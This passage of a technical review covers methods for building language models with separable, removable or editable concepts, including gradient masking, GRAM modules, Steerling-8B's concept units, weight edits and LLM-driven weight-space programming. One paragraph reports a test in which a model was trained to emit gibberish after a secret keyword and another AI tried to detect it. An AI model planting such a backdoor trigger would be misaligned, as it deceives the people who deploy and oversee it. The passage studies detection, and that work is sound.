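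When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask. After the designated weights were deleted, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that number. This percentage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

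Shilov and colleagues also measured how strongly each text would change the weights if they applied no mask. Spanish text produced larger relative changes in the designated weights than in the others, as absorption predicts. The other weights changed only slightly less on Spanish than on English, which is surprising given how little Spanish they retained. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

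A more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens according to Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Some biology also appears in articles with other labels, so the labels were imperfect even without deliberate mislabeling. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

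At any given loss on general topics, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either the weak or the strict filter did. On the neighbouring subjects, the masked model had a final loss between those of the two filtered models, so it kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strictly filtered model lacked.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything:

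| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The removal is much more durable than RMU's. Its small advantage over the weak filter may only reflect a slightly worse model. A weakly filtered model stopped early in training, at the same general loss, recovered at the same pace in the later stages.

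The method worsens the model's general performance even when nobody deletes anything else from the data. Shilov and colleagues estimate that its loss on general topics matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute, though their introduction gives 6%. The gap was larger in the bilingual experiment, where the final English loss matched that of a filtered model about 80% of the way through training.

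### Removable modules

Developers may want to offer virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. They add one small module per subject to every MLP layer, whose output becomes

*E*_core(*h*) + Σ *mᵢ* *Eᵢ*(*h*)

Here *h* is the layer's input, *E*_core is the ordinary MLP, and *mᵢ* is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. In GRAM, the data's labels determine which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses afterwards, whereas a mixture-of-experts model learns where to send each token.

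The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). A labelled batch always updated the module for its subject, and updated the rest of the model half the time. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module was sometimes switched on so that the model would work with or without it.

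Roland and colleagues measure performance by how much training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. A compute ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, a model with its module for deadlines turned off had a ratio of 0.61 on stories about deadlines, and a model that had never seen the topic had a ratio of 0.65. Both ratios are far above zero because predicting these stories mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

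On the four real subjects, GRAM matched five separately filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute. So did LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains small add-on matrices on top of a finished model that has never seen the four subjects. GRAM's modules worked together when several were on, so four modules give 16 possible combinations, whereas LoRA's add-ons interfered with one another. GRAM also did better when the researchers removed half of the labels, with an average ratio of 0.60 on the switched-off subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

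The relearning attempts used about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped adversary to recover some of the knowledge, as happens with filtered models. The method gave results close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model at each size from 2 billion up. They don't yet know how instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, would affect the separation. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

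A module gives a much less precise location for a concept than a neuron or a channel does. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, and nothing in the training encourages a neuron inside it to represent a single concept. A researcher can switch off the virology module without being able to find the part that handles vaccines or understand how the module works.

### Predictions that pass through named units

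A concept bottleneck assigns each chosen concept to its own unit. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification. A network that identifies birds might first predict whether the bird has a red wing or a short beak, then choose the species using only those predictions. Training needs labels for the species and for each concept. If an incorrect beak prediction leads to the wrong species, a person can correct that unit's value and see whether the species prediction changes.

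Text involves far more concepts than anyone can list, so a language model limited to named units would lose a lot of information. For generative models, Ismail and colleagues (2024) added unnamed units that learn whatever the named ones miss. Training also penalizes these units for duplicating the named concepts.

The company Guide Labs applied this idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its launch post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token it generates to its input, human concepts and training data. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in several masked tokens at a time instead of always predicting the next one.

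*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report from June 2026, describes how it works. An annotation system gave concept labels to about 11 billion short passages, using a library of over 33,000 concepts. The transformer's layers produce a final vector *h* for each token, and a concept module then splits it into three parts:

*h* = Σ *kᵢKᵢ* + Σ *uⱼUⱼ* + *ε*

The activations *kᵢ* represent the named concepts, and the activations *uⱼ* represent unnamed concepts that the model learns. Each concept has its own learned direction, *Kᵢ* or *Uⱼ*. The residual *ε* is what the concepts don't capture.

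The output layer is linear, so each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly. If the "dessert" unit has an activation of 0.8 and its direction has a dot product of 2.5 with the output weights for "cream", the unit adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the score for "cream".

The labels apply to whole passages, so they don't specify which tokens express a concept. Training combines a unit's activations over a passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

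1 − Π (1 − *kₜ*)

where *kₜ* is the unit's activation at token *t*. One token at 0.95 gives 95%, as intended. But 150 tokens at 0.02 each also give 95%, so a unit can satisfy the label without locating the concept in the passage.

### The path around the concepts

The residual lets information reach the output without passing through any concept unit. Because *ε* is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up to the transformer's original vector when all of them are in use, so the module describes that vector without restricting it. Guide Labs randomly drops the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it, which forces the concept units to carry useful information.

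By the company's measure, the concept units account for 87.6% of the contributions to the model's output scores. That figure combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute. It also adds up contributions regardless of sign. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, concepts account for 91% by this measure, even though their contributions cancel and the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

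The concept module also comes after all the transformer's layers. It can identify which concepts are present in the final vector, but the attention heads and neurons that produced them are as dense as in any other model. The technical report makes the same distinction and doesn't claim that every neuron or attention head is understandable.

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. A language model rated how well each named concept's name matches the words the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This rating is more informative than the company's other interpretability scores because training doesn't directly optimise it.

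People checked a small sample of the concept library by judging whether words typical of each concept formed a recognisable idea. They judged that the words did in 55% of cases and that they were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated the library's names slightly higher than names written by other people, at 3.98 compared with 3.50 out of 5. The study supports the names of many concepts, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the concepts as their names suggest.

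All of these results come from Guide Labs. Outsiders can run the model, but Guide Labs did not include the training code in its released package. This makes it hard to train a similar model without the concept labels to check what the labels contributed.

Steerling-8B's named concept activations feed directly into the output scores, but the same information could also reach the output through the discovered concepts or the residual, so turning off a named unit might change little. A forum post about the launch, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. That goes too far for Steerling-8B, given the direct connection to its output scores.

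### Leakage

A named unit can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Researchers call this concept leakage. The technical report gives the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender.

Suppose the sports unit's activation is 0.9 in articles about men's teams and 0.8 in articles about women's teams. Both values count as detecting sports, and the penalty for missing the label differs by only about 0.1. If the unit's direction raises the score of "he" relative to "she" by 20 times the activation, the difference of 0.1 in activation changes that gap by 2, which changes the odds by a factor of about seven. Other units can cancel the part of this effect that is the same for both kinds of article. Training to reduce the prediction loss may therefore lead the model to encode gender in the sports unit.

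Attribution would still be numerically correct, because changing the unit would affect the scores exactly as its activation and direction imply. But the unit's name would be wrong, so someone who turned off "sports" would also change the pronouns, and someone who looked for gender under its own name might miss it.

Guide Labs uses a form of teacher forcing to reduce leakage. For a share of the training examples, it replaces the predicted activations with the true labels before the output layer uses them. A label is the same for men's and women's teams, so encoding gender in the activation doesn't improve the output on those examples. But the share falls from 100% during training, and training rewards leakage again on examples where the output layer uses the predicted activations.

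Another penalty reduces the correlation between the named and discovered parts of the vector. It changes only the discovered part, so it can stop discovered concepts from duplicating "sports" but can't remove gender from the "sports" unit. It also measures only linear relationships.

### Concepts without a label

Researchers who choose a concept's location in advance don't have to search for it, as they do with other methods. Virology stays in its own module, and "dessert" keeps its unit, even if they retrain the model from a different random seed. They also don't need prompts that make the model use the concept, which they did need to find circuits in the weight-sparse models.

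However, someone first has to think of the concept and label it. Absorption extends a label to similar text, but developers have little control over how far. The California channel also came to represent Oregon and Texas, which nobody had labelled. This spread helps if the aim is to catch every text about viruses, but deleting the region may also remove related knowledge that the developers wanted to keep. Some of that loss is unavoidable because ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, as Cloud and colleagues point out.

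Most of the tests with missing labels also removed them at random, so the labelled texts were representative of the rest. A real classifier might recognise virology in journal articles but miss it in laboratory manuals. The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology tokens suggest that absorption can extend somewhat beyond the labelled examples, but Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data as an open question.

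The discovered concepts in Steerling-8B partly make up for the limits of its library. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode, none of which the company had labelled. But the company had to identify these units after training, much as researchers do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

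## Editing separated features

A separated feature can be easy to find and still be a poor place to edit, like the "sports" unit that also encodes gender.

### How to judge an edit

Suppose a developer edits a model to name Lyon as the capital of France. The model should then complete the target sentence, "The capital of France is", with "Lyon". It should still name Madrid as the capital of Spain, since changing that would be a side effect. The edit should also work on new phrasings. If the model still answers "Paris" when asked where the French president works, the edit has changed its response to one sentence but not the fact. The edit should also last through a long answer and later training.

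A stronger edit usually has more effect on the target and also more side effects. A fair comparison between two methods therefore holds either the target effect or the side effects fixed.

Researchers can change an activation while the model runs, which they call steering, or they can change a weight permanently. Suppose a neuron has activation *a* and output weights *w*, so it adds *aw* to the residual stream. Steering adds a vector *v* to the stream at the tokens the researcher chooses:

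*aw* + *v*

Adding *v* to the neuron's output weights instead gives

*a*(*w* + *v*) = *aw* + *av*

The results are the same when *a* is 1, but the weight edit does nothing when *a* is 0. The weight edit is therefore only as selective as the neuron. If the neuron fires for both cats and cars, an edit meant for cats also affects cars.

Steering needs extra code in every run and leaves the stored model unchanged. A weight edit is saved in the model file, so every copy includes it, although further training can undo it. Adjusting a channel through a bridge between a sparse and a dense model is steering, while deleting a gradient-routed region is a weight edit.

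### Promoting a word at one unit

Oskin tested weight edits on his 12-layer model, whose MLP units compute "*A* and *B*" or "*A* and not *B*". To make a unit promote a token *T*, he adds

β*E*[*T*]

to the unit's output weights. *E*[*T*] is the token's embedding, and β sets the strength. He took this operation from earlier work on editing facts, including ROME, a method from 2022 that changes a fact by editing an MLP layer in the middle of a model. His experiment tests whether his units are better places for such an edit than ordinary neurons.

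He measures efficacy by how strongly the edit promotes *T* where the unit fires. He measures side effects, or collateral, by the KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-token predictions where the unit does not fire. For each unit, he adjusts β until efficacy reaches 2 nats, then compares the collateral.

Among 294 units in Oskin's model, collateral was lowest for those that fired rarely and crisply. Units within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on at least 90% of tokens had a median collateral of 0.000045. The median was 0.017, about 370 times higher, for units that were this close on fewer than half of tokens. Oskin can therefore choose where to edit from a unit's firing pattern alone. But most of the units with the highest collateral were in layer 0, so depth may explain some of this difference.

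He then compared his units with the neurons of a conventional GELU model of the same size:

| Layers | Collateral of GELU neurons, as a multiple of the new units' |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.9 |
| 6–8 | 184 |
| 9–11 | 52 |

His headline figure of 50 to 184 times greater locality comes from the lower half of the table. In layers 1, 2 and 4, the logical outputs fire so rarely that he found no unit to edit.

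### What the 184-fold ratio measures

The ratio compares how much an edit leaks while its unit is off. GELU neurons leak because they are rarely exactly zero and can output values as low as −0.17 when their input is negative. Oskin's deeper units usually stay much closer to zero.

The ratio also makes the difference in leakage look larger than it is, because for small changes in score the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose an edit raises the score of *T* by 2 when its unit is fully on, and the original model gives *T* a probability of 1%. If the unit's activation is 0.1 when it is off, the edit still raises the score by 0.2, and the divergence is about 0.0002. If the activation is 0.01, the score rises by 0.02 and the divergence is about 0.000002, so a leak ten times smaller gives a divergence a hundred times smaller. By this rule, ratios of 184 and 52 correspond to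 leaks about 14 and 7 times smaller.

Tokens where the unit fires never count as collateral, whatever the text is about, so a unit that fires cleanly for both cats and cars could get an excellent score even if the developer wanted to change only cats. When Oskin counted every token, edits to the two models caused similar total changes, with a divergence of 0.019 for his units and 0.026 for GELU neurons. He concludes that his units concentrate an edit's effect without reducing it overall.

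A comparison with ReLU neurons would be more demanding. It would show whether the logical units offer more than an output of exactly zero when inactive. A ReLU neuron already has this property, so editing its output weights has no direct effect on tokens where it is inactive, though the edit could still affect them through attention. The top-k rule in weight-sparse transformers also sets inactive neurons to exactly zero, so those models might do well on this measure too.

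In Oskin's model, editing a unit tended to cause more side effects when the unit's output corresponded to a recognisable category of words (rank correlation 0.48). A researcher who picked units in this model for their clearly nameable effects would tend to cause more side effects than one who looked only at how the units fire.

### Writing a concept instead of a word

Making a model more likely to write "France" is different from making it continue as though the text were about France. For the second kind of edit, Oskin computes a vector from the activations at a given layer:

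*d* = average when the concept is in the context − average when it is not

Adding *d* in the middle of the network lets later layers respond to it. To test this, he put a genuine mention of the concept before the prompt and recorded the unedited model's predictions. He then measured how far the edited model was from those predictions without the mention:

| Concept | No edit | Edit with *d* | Edit with the token's embedding |
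|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.77 | 0.45 | 13–30 |
| Ocean | 0.60 | 0.31 | 13–30 |

The edit with *d* closed a little under half of the gap and promoted related words such as "Paris" and "French". The embedding mostly promoted the concept word itself. Oskin says the embedding was injected late in the network, so the difference may depend on the layer as well as the vector. A divergence of 13 or more also suggests that the embedding edit was too strong.

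### A unit for "king and France"

Each of these units multiplies two operands, so Oskin could make one that responds to a combination of concepts. He replaced both sets of input weights in one layer 6 unit so that operand *A* detected "king" and operand *B* detected "France". He computed each set as a difference of averages like the one above. On new contexts, the unit's output *AB* reached 0.35 when both concepts were present and stayed at zero when either was missing.

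The peak is low because a single token rarely carries both concepts strongly. The experiment also measured only whether the unit fired. To complete the edit, he would have to give the unit output weights and show that the model's text changes for French kings but not for English kings or French cheese.

Oskin argues that an ordinary neuron cannot do this, because it adds its inputs together. That is too strong, since a ReLU neuron with a suitable bias can compute

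ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

which is 1 when *a* and *b* are both 1, and 0 when either is 0. The ordinary neuron does fail when the strengths vary. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, it fires at 1, whereas multiplying by a *B* of zero gives zero whatever the value of *A*. The new unit therefore offers a more reliable "and", along with two separate places to write the concepts.

### Penalising units that fire together

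Many operands in the original model fired together, with an average correlation of 0.51 in absolute value. Oskin therefore trained new versions with a decorrelation penalty:

λ · average of *Rᵢⱼ*² over all pairs of different operands *i* and *j*

*Rᵢⱼ* is the correlation between two operands over the tokens in a batch. Two identical detectors have a correlation of 1 and incur the full penalty, while two unrelated ones incur none.

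| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between operands | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Later units that read a concept, on average | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| Most units that read one concept | about 1,200 | 46 |
| Components that make up a unit's input, on average | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Operands that count as legible | 78.7% | 62.2% |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 143 | 133 |

With the penalty, each unit has its own combination of inputs from many sources and its output goes to few other units, whereas a few concepts feed into a great many units without it.

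In the original model, changing a concept meant editing a group of units that fire together (median size 562), and collateral rose from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edits got stronger. With the penalty, Oskin could edit a single unit, and collateral stayed near 0.0001 at every strength.

The fall from 562 units to one partly results from how the groups are defined. Each group consists of units that fire together, and the penalty stops units from firing together. Suppose a concept appears on 10% of tokens. If ten units each detect every case, their correlations are 1 and they form a group of ten. If each unit instead detects a different tenth of the cases, their correlations are about −0.01 and each forms a group of one, but changing the concept everywhere still requires editing all ten. Oskin writes that the penalty spread each concept wider. He could test whether a concept sits on one unit by editing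 that unit and trying the concept in many new phrasings.

The penalty removed the worst places to edit but didn't improve the best ones. No unit had collateral much above 0.003, whereas some in the original model reached 0.1. But typical collateral for editing one unit was around 0.0005, about ten times the median for the original model's crisp units. The large improvement comes from comparing edits to one unit with edits to a whole group.

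Some predictions became easier to explain. In the conventional model, about 1,200 components contributed to predicting "than" after "The cat is much bigger", compared with 31 in the original logical model and 15 with the penalty. The short list includes units that respond to words such as "longer" and "more". Other predictions, such as the word after "They will never", still drew on hundreds of components.

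### The cost of not sharing

Accurate detectors for related concepts are often correlated. Suppose 2% of tokens concern royalty and half of those concern kings. A perfect royalty detector and a perfect king detector then have a correlation of 0.70, so keeping both increases the penalty. The model can avoid this by dropping the royalty detector and spreading the parts of that concept it needs across several other units. The longer input descriptions in the table suggest that something like this happened.

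Sharing may matter most for unfamiliar combinations. A model with a shared royalty unit only has to connect a rare royal title to that unit to use what it has already learned about crowns, palaces and succession. Without the shared unit, it may have to learn each connection separately. Oskin raises this risk but did not measure it, and his quality tests could miss it because they use text much like the training data. He also expects rebuilding concepts to become a drawback when a model has fewer parameters to spare.

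### Why finding a concept may not show where to edit it

Hase and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on editing a concept where researchers find it. They used causal tracing to locate facts in ordinary language models. This method corrupts the input, then restores activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The layers it identified did not predict where editing would best change the fact.

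The result makes sense because an edit can override a fact without changing the layer that supplies it. Suppose layer 6 raises the score of "Paris" by 3 relative to "Lyon", and deleting that contribution leaves the two cities tied. An edit in layer 9 that adds 5 to "Lyon" makes it win by 2, although layer 6 still supplies the old fact. If a new phrasing of the question doesn't activate the edited part of layer 9, the model answers "Paris" again.

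Oskin cites a similar result for sparse autoencoders from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a feature's interpretability is only a weak guide to how useful it is for steering. He argues that this criticism doesn't apply to his edits, because training created the units, the edits change weights, and he scores leakage instead of nameability. But the correlation between nameable units and greater collateral supports the criticism. His units were good places to edit because they fired cleanly, whether or not anyone could name their effects.

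Separation should help more with removing a concept than with replacing one answer with another. If every path that uses the concept passes through one unit, deleting that unit removes the concept from all of them. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this in their weight-sparse models, where freezing a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task. When an edit replaces an answer, however, a later layer can still override the result.

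A direct test would use a single model trained for separation. Researchers would edit a concept at its own unit and then at units chosen without regard to meaning, adjusting each edit to have the same effect on the target. They would then compare the edits' side effects, whether they hold under new phrasings, and whether they survive further training. Oskin compared side effects across units, but he did not test paraphrases of an edited fact or retrain the edited model. The bridge experiments of Gao and colleagues don't settle this either, because each changed one hand-picked channel. It is therefore still unknown whether the finding of Hase and colleagues applies to separated features.

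### Editing features found after training

Developers can also edit an ordinary model using features that a sparse autoencoder finds. In *Sparse feature circuits*, Marks and colleagues made a classifier work better on new data by removing features that people judged irrelevant to its task. Removing features this way changes the model's activations, so developers have to do it in every run.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used such features to edit weights permanently. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of activations in an image classifier, just before the weights that score each class. To suppress a feature, he multiplies each of those weights by

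max(0, 1 − α|*cⱼ*|)

where *cⱼ* is the feature's share of activation coordinate *j* and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, a coordinate where *cⱼ* is 0.8 keeps 20% of its weight, and one where it is 0.1 keeps 90%.

In a classifier with ten classes, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. The method also worked on a vision transformer. With 100 classes, side effects were still limited but larger, because the classes shared more features.

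These are easy conditions for an edit. No layers follow the edited weights, so no later computation can compensate for the edit or be broken by it. A feature that identifies one class at this point is also close to the classifier's output for that class. A developer could stop the model from choosing "church" by lowering that class's bias. An adapted version of ROME and ordinary steering with the same features both did about as well as Flovik's edit.

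His "tower" feature is more informative because the classifier uses it for several classes. It responds to churches and tall petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but barely changed accuracy on churches, probably because churches have other distinctive features such as stained glass. Accuracy on chainsaws rose slightly. A developer who had seen the images that activate the feature might have expected accuracy to fall at least as much on churches as on petrol pumps, and could hardly have predicted the change for chainsaws.

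### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post on whether a language model can edit another network's weights without concept labels or special training. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a Python environment and the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. Astra could run the small model on up to 50 batches of practice math problems.

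In 85 of its first 96 answers, the small model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. It subtracted this direction from 64 columns of output weights in each of those layers, changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

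| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Math answers that reached the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit was very successful at what it targeted, and it worked on problems that Astra had not practised on. The rise in instruction following is some evidence against harmful side effects. But the edit probably didn't teach the model any mathematics, since the share of answers that finished rose by about 60 percentage points, more than enough to account for the 40-point gain on MATH-500. When the MIT team repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the model's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

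### The same repair in different weights

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the Qwen experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how many practice batches it could run. It changed the model's output rather than the looping direction, by scaling the final normalisation and adjusting the scores of the word "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

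Scaling down the final normalisation makes the model's choice of tokens more random. If one token scores 4 above another, it is about 55 times as likely. Halving the scores cuts the gap to 2 and makes the token only about 7 times as likely, so the model has more chances to leave a loop. This change alone raised MATH-500 to 21–22% and produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval, so much of the apparent improvement in following instructions required no change to how the model represents them.

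Astra changed layers 15 and 19, and Claude changed the output. Both repairs largely stopped the looping, but neither shows where the loop starts or whether the edited weights have other functions.

An ordinary search also found a repair. *Tree-Ising* (Salloum and Ali, 2026) applied an optimisation algorithm to the two layers Astra had chosen and scored 54.6% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit under the same conditions, while changing 13–17% fewer weights. The search started from Astra's choice of layers, so the result doesn't show that Astra's analysis was useless. But a higher score is weak evidence that an editor understands a network, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that search can produce the same improvement.

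Results are more modest in broader tests. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), leading models could read small networks and write working controllers for simple tasks, but they could not yet repair language models reliably or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports better results when the editor gets sixteen examples of the desired behaviour. It also measures side effects and performance on new inputs, which a single benchmark score leaves out.

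### Networks written to be readable

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, checked other parts of the MIT work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They repeated an experiment in which Astra writes all the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Their three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original. They did not repeat the Qwen edit, but they cite an analysis in which its benefit shrank sharply under other sampling settings.

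The network in the MIT post is an extreme case of separated features. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those six track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. When Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's networks to Claude and to another copy of Astra, each translated the weights into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. With such a network, a developer could find the rule to change and work out the consequences before changing it.

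That clarity depends on having a rule to write down. Without showing Astra any images, Goworek and colleagues also asked it to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and training a network of the same size gives 96.7%.

Astra also had limited success reading trained language models. The researchers gave it two small models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra identified that model in all ten attempts when the bad examples ran throughout training. When they came only at the end, it was right in seven of ten, which could be chance. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour, so it could not have made a targeted repair.

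Researchers can also train a network to be easy to edit, whether or not people can interpret it. The earlier method Editable Neural Networks trains a model so that a few later training steps can correct one prediction without harming others. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) adapts this method to image models by applying the kinds of edit that a language model makes during training. This approach optimises directly for successful edits, whereas separation methods optimise for sparse or distinct units, with editability as a by-product.

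## What sparsity costs in capability and compute

Separating a model's concepts can make it predict text less well than an ordinary model of the same size. A developer can often make up for this by training a larger model, which takes more computation. The same method can therefore show worse predictions when models are compared at equal size, or a need for more computation when they are compared at equal loss. A model with separated concepts may also match an ordinary model on familiar text but be worse at combining what it has learned in new situations.

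### Loss against circuit size

Gao and colleagues compared each model's pretraining loss with the average size of its circuits. The best models form a frontier, meaning no other model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves this trade-off, because it makes the circuits smaller and also lowers the loss. Training on more text doesn't improve both, because the circuits generally grow.

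Anyone who uses the method has to choose a point on this frontier. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* uses 75% zeros for its main comparison, partly to keep the circuits readable. That leaves about 100 million nonzero weights in its 416-million-parameter design, far more than in any of the models Gao and colleagues compared.

The trade-off also depends on how researchers measure interpretability. In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced each node's activation with one of two values. A circuit that still works after this change is easier to explain because the exact size of each activation doesn't matter. The results were noisy, but among models of the same size, those with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test and also had lower loss, so by this measure sparsity had no benefit. This may be because a model with few connections stores more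 information in the strength of each activation, as in the bracket-counting channel, which has three meaningful levels.

### Why overlapping features lower the loss

Removing superposition should raise the loss because overlapping features let a model represent more with the same number of dimensions. In the toy model with three features and two dimensions, overlap reduced the error about 65-fold when each feature was on 1% of the time.

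*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how this benefit changes as a model gets wider. It used a similar toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and controlled superposition by changing the training rule. One version of the rule shrinks every feature's direction towards zero, so the model keeps only the most common features. The other pulls every direction towards length 1, so the model keeps nearly all the features, but their directions overlap.

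A model that drops the rarer features makes an error whenever one of them appears, so its error is proportional to their total frequency. A model that keeps all its features makes errors because their directions overlap. If *n* directions of length 1 share *m* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)))

or more. For three directions in two dimensions this gives 0.5, the size of the unwanted −0.5 readings in the triangle. When *n* is much larger than *m*, it is close to 1/√*m*. The error depends on the square of the overlap, so it is proportional to 1/*m* and halves each time the width doubles.

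For example, take 50,000 features whose frequencies fall as they do for words, so that the tenth most common feature is a tenth as frequent as the most common. The table applies the two formulas and gives each error as a percentage of its value at a width of 1,000:

| Width | Only the most common features kept | All features kept, with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 50% |
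| 4,000 | 65% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 12.5% |

The model without overlap has to be about seven times as wide to halve its error. Liu and colleagues also found that toy models with more superposition had lower error at the same width.

They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured how much the tokens' directions overlapped in the output layer. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted power of 1.

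This is only indirect evidence about the cost of removing superposition. Liu and colleagues did not train language models with less superposition, and they measured the directions of tokens, not of concepts inside the network. The wider models were also deeper, which could account for part of the improvement. Still, they suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, whereas sparse training tries to reduce it.

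A limit on nonzero weights removes much of the benefit of overlap, because a neuron with one or two weights can't accurately read a direction spread over 1,000 channels. Widening the model gives more concepts their own channels, which helps explain why it improves the frontier.

The frontier between loss and circuit size doesn't show how much more compute a wider model needs. If two connected layers are each made seven times as wide, the weight matrix between them has about 50 times as many entries. If the hardware processes every entry, compute for that matrix also grows about 50-fold, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

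### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. If the dense model takes one day to train, the sparse one would take between 100 days and 2.7 years on the same machines.

Much of this work is multiplying by zero. For the example matrix with 4,000 nonzero weights in 4 million positions, ordinary software still performs 4 million multiplications per token, but at most 4,000 of them affect the result.

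Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, can't easily skip the zeros. Most of a GPU's speed comes from its tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and so can't pick out scattered nonzero weights. The general-purpose CUDA cores can, but on Nvidia's H100 they are about 16 times slower, performing about 60 trillion operations a second compared with about 989 trillion for the tensor cores.

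If only arithmetic speed mattered, the CUDA cores would be faster than the tensor cores once fewer than one weight in 16 was nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below about one in 100. Scattered weights also take longer to fetch from memory, and the chip can't reuse them as efficiently. If the running time fell in proportion to the number of nonzero weights below one in 100, a matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 would run about ten times faster on the CUDA cores than on the tensor cores.

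Tensor cores have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This mode can at most double their speed, and Gao and colleagues generally gained less. It is also poorly suited to extreme sparsity, because with one nonzero weight in 1,000, the chip would still process 500 positions for each nonzero weight.

### What better software could recover

Gao and colleagues optimised their method for interpretability rather than speed. They wrote some faster kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU, but their training code, which they chose to keep easy to change, couldn't make full use of them. Their estimate is therefore for a method that others could make faster.

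To choose which weights to keep, the standard software sorts all the values in a matrix to find the largest. The researchers instead guess a threshold, count how many values exceed it, and adjust the guess until the count is right. This was much faster, and they think an approximate count would be good enough until the last few training steps.

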